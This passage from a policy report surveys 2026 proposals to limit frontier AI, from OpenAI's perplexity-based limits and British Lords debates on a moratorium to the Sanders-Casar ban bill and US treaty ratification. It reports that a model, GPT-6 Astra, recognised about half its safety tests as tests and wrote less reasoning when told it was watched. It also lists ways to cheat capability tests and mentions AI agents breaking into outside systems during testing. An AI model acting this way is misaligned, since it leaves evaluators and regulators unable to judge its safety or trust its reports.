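A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The test for the first limit would be monitorability, meaning how well people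 can follow what a model is doing and why. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Altman and Brockman leave the limits to common standards among developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they give governments no specific role and do not state where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Their proposal is weaker on enforcement than their 2023 position, when they had an international authority in mind. Amodei would put his limits into law.

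To measure capability they propose using perplexity together with other evaluations. Pachocki had explained the idea on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it did on text it was not trained on, and a lower score is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm, which for a text of *N* tokens is

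log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(token that actually came next)

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the score can be converted into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. Pachocki's examples then look like this:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
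| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | New abilities that he cannot name |

He proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, but he did not suggest a figure.

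Pachocki conceded that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains made after pretraining, especially from reasoning. Text is never fully predictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large jump in ability.

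OpenAI's own graph shows that the third weakness is serious. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. Progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning. A 2023 agreement among developers to stay at GPT-4's score would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and hardly anything else OpenAI released before GPT-5.3. Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be a measurement artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

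### Compute limits and capability limits

The companies' proposals and the treaty drafts set the limit at different stages of a model's development. The comparison below includes dangerous-capability tests, which Amodei's proposed law would depend on.

| Limit on | Can the developer know before training? | Who measures | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the number of chips and the planned time | Inspectors at data centres | Hide chips |
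| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | Whoever holds the model and the test text | Train on less of whatever the test contains |
| Dangerous abilities | No | Evaluators with access to the finished model | Test badly, or train a model that recognises tests |

A perplexity limit avoids the worst defect of a FLOP limit, which is that algorithmic progress erodes it. A better pretraining algorithm lowers a model's perplexity, so the limit would account for the improvement without any ban on research. A member of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, made this point in a personal capacity. He was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Developers can also check perplexity repeatedly during a run, so they could stop when a model reached the limit.

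A treaty limit would need a measurement that rivals trust, and perplexity is poorly suited to this. OpenAI measures it on private code that outsiders cannot inspect. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of Microsoft's models because OpenAI shared its test text and Microsoft splits text into tokens in the same way. He called this a special case. Scores per byte would remove the difference in tokens, but developers would still need a common test text. A limit would also give developers, who now want to report low scores, a reason to want high ones. A company could train a model on less code so that it scored badly on a code test but was still very capable in biology. To notice this, inspectors from a rival country would have to examine the training data, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

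A model may also behave differently when it knows its dangerous abilities are being tested. When outside researchers examined GPT-6 Astra, it recognised about half of the tests as tests, according to Rodriguez. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. The researchers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. That evidence would not have been enough to enforce a ban on models above some level of danger unless the law put the burden of proof on the developer.

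Lifland therefore prefers to cap compute. His cap would apply to all the compute a company uses for AI research, not just to single training runs, so it would also cover the many small experiments behind algorithmic progress. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that regulators cannot reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case decisions would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Regulators would still need to make that judgement to set a compute limit.

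### Too weak, or self-serving

Other critics thought Amodei's law would do little to change the race. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Representative Greg Casar answered that Congress should ban superintelligence outright, as a bill he had introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders would do.

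Mowshowitz welcomes the embedded evaluators but reports that companies, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access they promised. He also doubts that risk reports would be hard to game. If Anthropic and OpenAI hesitate to open their files to evaluators they themselves invited, the Chinese inspectors whom Choussat and Khoja would send into American laboratories can expect more resistance.

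The accusation of self-interest is older than the essays. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it stirred up fear to obtain rules that would favour it over competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging from long experience of corporate claims that Amodei and his colleagues were sincere. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 revived the suspicion. The company had told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and described this as a risk to its business. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the run's original date, so nobody can confirm the delay. It accepts that something was moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

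Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a heavy loss, but the rise is poor evidence that the delay was a publicity stunt, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, has better evidence because he looks at lobbying. He agreed with much of Amodei's second essay, but said the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. In the essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws, wants the government to have wider powers to block models, and promises to make the five principles one of his priorities. Bullock doubts that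 promise and suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

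## The British government's answer to a proposed moratorium

ControlAI, the campaign group that promotes *A Narrow Path*, has lobbied British politicians since late 2024. On 29 January 2026 members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, asked the government whether it would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Nobody in the debate named *A Narrow Path*, the 2023 treaty, the MIRI agreement or a limit in FLOP, according to the official record (Hansard, 2026), so the minister was addressing the general idea of a halt. The British government does not appear to have responded publicly to any of the drafts.

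### What the peers asked for

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the debate and thanked ControlAI for its support. He wanted companies to develop superintelligence only in a safe and controllable way, and asked ministers to seek an international agreement to ensure this. He argued that companies would not slow down alone, because each speeds up when its competitors do. He argued that agreement was possible, pointing out that the Cold War powers had concluded a major nuclear treaty in the 1980s and that more than 98% of countries have ratified the ban on chemical weapons. He also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said a week earlier that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

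Four of the nine other peers who spoke before the minister backed a halt. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding regulation "our only hope", though he expected it to be even harder to enforce than to agree. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, wanted verifiable commitments from every major country developing AI. The Bishop of Hereford considered a moratorium the only safe course until machines had something like human wisdom and love, and people could shut them down safely.

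The fourth, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, listed ControlAI's proposals: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before release, and licences for advanced AI. These overlap with the proposals in *A Narrow Path*, but he did not mention its limit on training compute. He also cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent and told the House that every country had signed it within two years, though universal ratification took until 2009.

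Four of the five speakers who wanted a halt, all but Strasburger, are on the list of supporters that accompanies ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, and none of the other five speakers is. The debate therefore partly reflected whom ControlAI had already persuaded.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She suggested making researchers tell the government what they were working on. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable after talking to colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. He did not explain why, and most verification research is more hopeful about large data centres. Lord Patel, also an independent, agreed that moratoriums do not work and wanted AI to keep speeding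 up medical research. Lord Stevenson of Labour hoped the government would say it had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the fullest case against a halt. He argued that superintelligence would take far fewer resources to build than a nuclear weapon and would be much easier to hide, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it while the West held back. This is an objection to a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham's argument also does not fit how companies now train their best models, since a small hidden cluster would need decades to repeat one of the largest runs. He could still be right if algorithms improve enough.

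### The minister's reasons

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister for business and technology, replied for the government. She did not explicitly reject the proposal, and she did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". Her reasons must be inferred from what she offered instead and from her answers on 26 January, when Hunt had asked about plans to regulate superintelligence.

On that occasion, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she called superintelligence "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". In the debate she said only that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. The lack of a definition is a problem for a law that bans superintelligence by name, but much less of a problem for a compute cap. None of the peers made this point to her.

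Her second reason was that Britain already has regulators, and she said most AI should come under them at the point of use. She gave examples from data protection, broadcasting and finance. Clement-Jones had objected in advance that nobody could regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator. A simpler objection is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. That happened in the summer, when AI agents broke into outside systems. In a written statement to Parliament in September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, acknowledged that all the incidents began in testing or development environments. He added that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

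Lloyd relied most on the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. Companies were using its findings to strengthen their safeguards, and it was helping to distribute £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. But as Tarassenko had just reminded her, companies give the institute access voluntarily. A government might use its test results to decide when to call a halt, but the institute has no power to order one.

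She closed with national competitiveness, saying that "our resilience and strategic advantage are based on our being competitive" and that leading in the development and use of AI would "keep us safest of all". Hersey took this as the government's reason for dismissing the moratorium in a trade press report, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026). It is a reason not to stop alone, but if every country stopped, Britain would lose little ground to its competitors. Another minister had conceded on 8 January that American companies supply most of the leading models.

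Lloyd agreed that collaboration with other countries was essential. She cited British work at the UN and the Council of Europe, and a ten-member AI testing network that the institute coordinates. The network's members develop ways to measure AI systems but do not negotiate limits on them. Lloyd did not say why Britain could not propose a moratorium in the same forums. Neville-Jones gave a more candid explanation, that the United States would obstruct it.

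### The other debates

Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who had prepared his speech with ControlAI's help, had called on the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. In the same debate, according to Hansard, Lord Goldsmith came closest of any peer to the reasoning behind a compute cap. He said that the best AI depends on chips made with a few machines, and asked who should have access to those chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms.

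Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed with Goldsmith about the advantages of AI but did not answer his questions about chips. He mentioned compute only as something the government was investing in. "Safety is not about stopping progress," he said, and he doubted that a single bill could regulate AI. When Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, asked him on 3 February to give a date for regulation, Leong said that the government would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive. He also said that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, a more definite statement than Lloyd had made the week before.

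Peers from several parties repeatedly raised Labour's 2024 manifesto commitment to binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Clement-Jones complained on 26 January that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft law in 18 months, and Lloyd declined to speculate about future legislation. In July, when a peer asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

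### What the signatories signed

The campaign's best-known result is the number of politicians who support ControlAI. The fullest account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff gathered the signatures over 16 months and more than 160 meetings.

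The signatories endorsed a four-sentence statement. It notes that leading scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but does not itself assert that risk. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not include a moratorium, a treaty or a limit on compute, so a politician could sign it and still oppose all three.

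The 93 signatories at Westminster are about 6% of its roughly 650 MPs and 800 peers. The assessment gives a higher figure, 8.9%, apparently because it divides all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. More usefully, it compares the campaign with others, including the one Friends of the Earth launched for a climate law in 2005. That campaign won the signatures of 412 MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signatures can lead to legislation, but only if the government takes up the bill, as it did then.

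Companies had far better access than ControlAI to the ministers who decide on such proposals. Official disclosures show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. According to the assessment, a meeting does not prove influence.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with ControlAI's help and the support of 11 other MPs. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. This power could help enforce a compute cap, but the amendment reserves it as a last resort and would not limit training. The amendment would also define superintelligence in law, as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international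 stability. Lloyd had cited the lack of a definition. This one describes what a system can do, but includes no test that could be applied before training.

In September Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by ControlAI. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom and create monitoring and control powers. Sobel also wanted Britain to pursue a worldwide prohibition. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

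These signatories are a better measure of support for a halt than the 125 because they asked for a ban, though there are fewer of them. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

### The change in the autumn

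Ministers' language about superintelligence changed during the year. In January Lloyd said that it might not be achievable. In October Narayan said that the world was crossing into "the age of superintelligence" and that developers must build machines that leave humans in charge, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. But Breese (2026) reported that month in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

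On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", because systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how they manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027.

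The table compares the government's position after that announcement with what ControlAI's supporters had asked for.

| Demand | Who made it | Government position, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that superintelligence could cause extinction | Fairfax, Foster | Warns of "significant harm" and loss of control, without mentioning extinction |
| Ban its development in Britain | Fairfax, Sobel, the September letter | Rejected in September |
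| Seek an international halt or prohibition | Hunt, Fairfax, the September letter | Seeks an agreement on control, openness and outside checks, without a halt |
| Binding rules for the most powerful AI | The 125 signatories | Asks companies to be transparent; the bill it promises to pass is about cyber security |

The government had moved furthest on international action. In January Lloyd listed existing forums. By November the prime minister was making an AI agreement the main aim of the G20 presidency, which the September letter had requested in part. ControlAI, which says it has briefed the prime minister's office and more than 150 parliamentarians, may have helped. But Burnham attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with company leaders, including Dario Amodei and Hassabis. The summer's incidents and a cyberattack on the welfare department, which he said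 had used AI tools, would probably have alarmed any government.

Burnham's guardrails resemble Amodei's proposals more than ControlAI's, since Burnham and Amodei both rely on disclosure and independent evaluators. Neither man's proposals limit training compute, although evaluators inside companies could later help check compliance with a limit. The G20 works by consensus, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with the position of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

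## Whether the United States would accept a cap

Any international agreement would need the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and most of the chips. The Trump administration does not appear to have commented on any of the treaty drafts, but it has publicly opposed both international control of AI and a deliberate slowdown. One bill in Congress would forbid large training runs, but only temporarily and only inside the United States.

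### The administration's position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later, President Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He described AI development as a race, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. That week he also received Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The day after announcing the talks, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

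Kratsios's objection applies more to the 2023 treaty and MIRI's September 2025 draft, which both rely on an international agency, than to the later MIRI agreement. That agreement relies on two governments that monitor each other and can each veto decisions, which an administration that dislikes UN bodies might accept. Trump's remark about brakes applies to every draft, because all of them are meant to slow AI development.

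On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord sets no limit on training compute, though auditors who saw records of chip use could in principle confirm that a company respected one.

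Trump's other measures are similar. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. That would exclude both the bans and the lower thresholds in several drafts. Gizmodo reported that in October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". There is no sign that the administration changed its view of a slowdown during the autumn.

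### A bill that would forbid large training runs

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest thing in Congress to a compute cap. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version the next day. Only one of the bill's two main parts uses a compute threshold.

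The first part of the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system would count if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), is broader. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors might argue that the best models of 2026 already meet that description. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (Orlando Advocate), uses the narrower terms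 "exceeds" and "most domains".

The second part is a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. During the pause, The Standard reports, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy those they had not yet released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and the department's approval before each deployment.

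The bill contains a compute cap, at ten times the limit in the MIRI agreement. During the pause, an American company could still train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at about 3×10^24 FLOP. The bill is stricter about models above the cap, because the pause would allow no further training on them, while the MIRI agreement would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Taken literally, the bill would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous ability, even though the new department is supposed to supervise such work.

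The length and strictness of the pause would depend on the executive. The president nominates the secretary, who would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly, issue weak rules and accept a higher threshold, while one who favoured it could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

Some of the wording resembles that of published drafts. MIRI's September 2025 draft also defines superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The 10^25 figure is the licensing level in *A Narrow Path* but also the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" appears in President Biden's 2023 order. The sponsors do not appear to credit any treaty draft, and these overlaps are too slight to show that they used one.

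Counting compute also has support beyond progressives. A 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, uses a compute threshold of 10^26 and asks for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill concerns testing and evaluation rather than a cap.

The Sanders-Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. It would also make allied coordination and export controls part of US policy. In their summaries, the sponsors do not propose limiting compute through those agreements. Sanders went further in a public appeal reported by Mint, asking Trump and Xi to discuss a treaty to pause advanced AI and prevent superintelligence. He cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent. Congress can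 urge a president to negotiate but cannot easily force him to, because American courts treat negotiation with foreign governments as the president's job.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes his reply that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". His reply addresses the preference for self-regulation but not the worry about China, because the pause would start at once and a treaty might take years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it opened in March 2003. It was formed mostly from existing agencies, so a department built from nothing would probably need longer. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, the American lead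 could disappear before the new department had written its rules.

Some AI company employees supported the bill. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. But even some groups that want action on superintelligence withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and called for "a more measured approach", although he had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. In November the bill was still in committee in both chambers.

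### What members of Congress asked MIRI for

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that many people, "including members of the U.S. House of Representatives and the Senate", had asked what specific legislation would help. The September draft was part of MIRI's answer.

According to MIRI, some members of Congress asked for legislative proposals before the treaty draft existed, though they did not necessarily want a treaty. MIRI gives no names, numbers or parties, and no member seems to have confirmed the account in public, so it is evidence of little more than early curiosity among some lawmakers. MIRI distinguishes between modest laws that Congress could pass soon and ambitious ones that would address the core of the problem, and admits that it has much more to say about the ambitious ones. It did not expect anyone to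 adopt the treaty soon, so a member who wanted a bill for the current session would have received a proposal suited to a different political situation.

No member of Congress appears to have publicly endorsed or criticised the September draft or the MIRI agreement by name. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections are a large part of the MIRI agreement, but he did not mention a limit on training.

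### Sovereignty, cheating and the lead

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes the bluntest domestic case against an international agreement. It attacks the "Pacing the Frontier" letter from AI company employees and does not discuss any treaty draft. It mainly objects that an international committee would take over the American government's authority and decide, subjectively, how fast progress may go. The letter's signatories would probably fill the committee, because experts who disagreed would not want to join.

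The complaint about subjective decisions applies more strongly to Plan A's capability ceiling than to a limit in FLOP. The MIRI agreement would give the United States a veto, so no committee could outvote it. But Chinese inspectors could delay an American training run, and a critic could fairly call that a loss of sovereignty.

The terms for leaving are a greater loss, though Dossier does not mention them. Most treaties let a country withdraw and resume what it was doing, but the MIRI agreement would require the United States to give up its large AI clusters before leaving. A senator who accepted the rest of the text might refuse to give up the ability to change course.

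Supporters of an agreement can reply that the United States already lets international inspectors visit its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention requires a warrant if the owner objects, and it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress wrote the same national security exception into a compute agreement, China would want one too, and inspectors might be unable to enter the military sites where a secret project would be safest.

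Dossier's second argument is that only the United States would comply. Dossier compares a pacing agreement to the Paris climate agreement, under which President Obama promised to cut emissions immediately while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030. The comparison is poor, because countries choose their own targets under the Paris agreement and face no penalty for missing them. The treaty drafts set one limit for everyone and provide for inspections, and the MIRI agreement adds sanctions. Dossier is also wrong that China did nothing, since it has built more wind and solar power than any other country.

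A better precedent for the same fear is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. That convention had no inspection system, so the example strengthens the case for verification as much as the case against agreements. Dossier believes that an AI agreement with China would be "unverifiable by its nature", partly because satellites cannot detect AI progress as they detect emissions. But satellites can detect large data centres, so Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts about smaller sites would have given Dossier a stronger argument.

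The third objection is Trump's own, that the country that wins superintelligence wins everything. If he is right, even a lead of a few months might be enough to win, and giving it up would do the United States great harm. The same training limit for both countries would also restrict the United States more than China, because the United States has more chips. It would keep some of that advantage, since it could use the chips to run more copies of existing models.

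The drafters reject Trump's premise because they expect the country that first built an uncontrollable superintelligence to lose along with everyone else. Someone confident that companies can control superintelligence has good reason to agree with Trump, but someone who doubts it should give the American lead much less weight. If the first superintelligence really decides everything, China has the same reason to fear an American victory. A mutual halt would then protect the United States if its lead turned out to be smaller than Trump thinks, but both sides would also have a stronger motive to cheat.

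### Preparing without committing

The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes a position between the bill and the White House. It wants the government and companies to work out in advance which research activities would be too dangerous, but it does not ask anyone to commit to these guidelines now. Its thresholds would apply to particular research activities, not total training compute.

Much of the preparation IFP proposes is for verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to build and test monitoring devices. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their consent. The government would also use its talks with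 China to draft guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures.

IFP accepts part of the industry's objection to a domestic pause. It thinks the government could probably enforce limits at home today by threatening legal action, but that this might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. It therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, to extend the American lead and give the country more time and leverage. IFP also argues that unprepared governments may resort to "draconian" measures after a disaster, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres. Sanders had introduced such a bill in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

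A future administration that wanted a cap would need most of what IFP recommends. Harack and colleagues expect the verification technology to take about five years, so delaying work on it now would limit what any president could sign later. IFP's approach could also fail if the technology arrives too late. IFP cites company leaders who expect full automation of AI research by 2028. If they are right, the government might recognise the danger before the monitoring devices were ready and have to choose between a crude agreement and none.

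The plan would require little from the White House. Trump could pay for verification research and still say that he was not slowing AI development. In Congress, the parts that concern chips have the best prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for new investigations of chip sales to China and stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Better records of where American chips go would help inspectors find undeclared facilities, although the lawmakers who want these records are trying to beat China, not reach an agreement with it.

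### The votes a cap would need

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Whether this rule applies to MIRI's text depends on which of four legal routes the president and Congress choose, not on MIRI's decision to call it an "agreement".

| Route | Approval | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators present | New START (2010), approved 71 to 26 |
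| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority in each house, though the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate | The 1972 interim agreement on US and Soviet missiles |
| Agreement by the president alone | President, within his own legal powers | The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow |
| Political commitment | President; not legally binding | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

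The last two routes are the fastest but would probably not be enough for a cap. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Both the 2023 treaty and the MIRI agreement would restrict military AI, so opponents could argue strongly that this law applies. Congress would also have to pass legislation to punish private companies that broke the limit, even if the Senate approved a treaty. The Sanders-Casar bill contains suitable penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for some individuals.

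Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections of November 2026, and Lau and colleagues give them 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If every senator voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 to 48, and opponents argued that inspectors could not reliably detect cheating.

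An ordinary law would not be much easier to pass than a treaty while Trump is president, because overriding his veto also takes two-thirds of each house. In the House, that is 290 members if all of them vote, about 31 more than the Democrats have. The Sanders-Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who introduced it with Casar, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. But the party's leaders have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own responsibilities.

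The election results are weak evidence of whether voters support a cap. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question did not separate fear of superintelligence from complaints about electricity, noise and water. In a survey cited by the Los Angeles Times, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by restricting data centres near their homes, without limiting any training run.

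MIRI's drafters expected an agreement to take one or two years from late 2025. On that schedule, Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, would have to sign it. A later president might be more willing to sign, but that president's successor could withdraw. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and Trump from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Congress could try to prevent withdrawal from a compute cap. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval, but no court has tested that law.

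## Whether China would accept a cap

China has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power, and its best AI companies are only months behind the American leaders. Its government does not appear to have commented on any of the treaty drafts. The best evidence of how it would respond is its officials' proposals and its conduct under older arms agreements.

For a policy hackathon that ControlAI co-hosted, one critic examined in detail how *A Narrow Path* would work in the Chinese political system. Two of the plan's co-authors commented on the critique. The critic wants a treaty that includes China but expects that this one would fail after China signed it.

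### Regulators that answer to the Party

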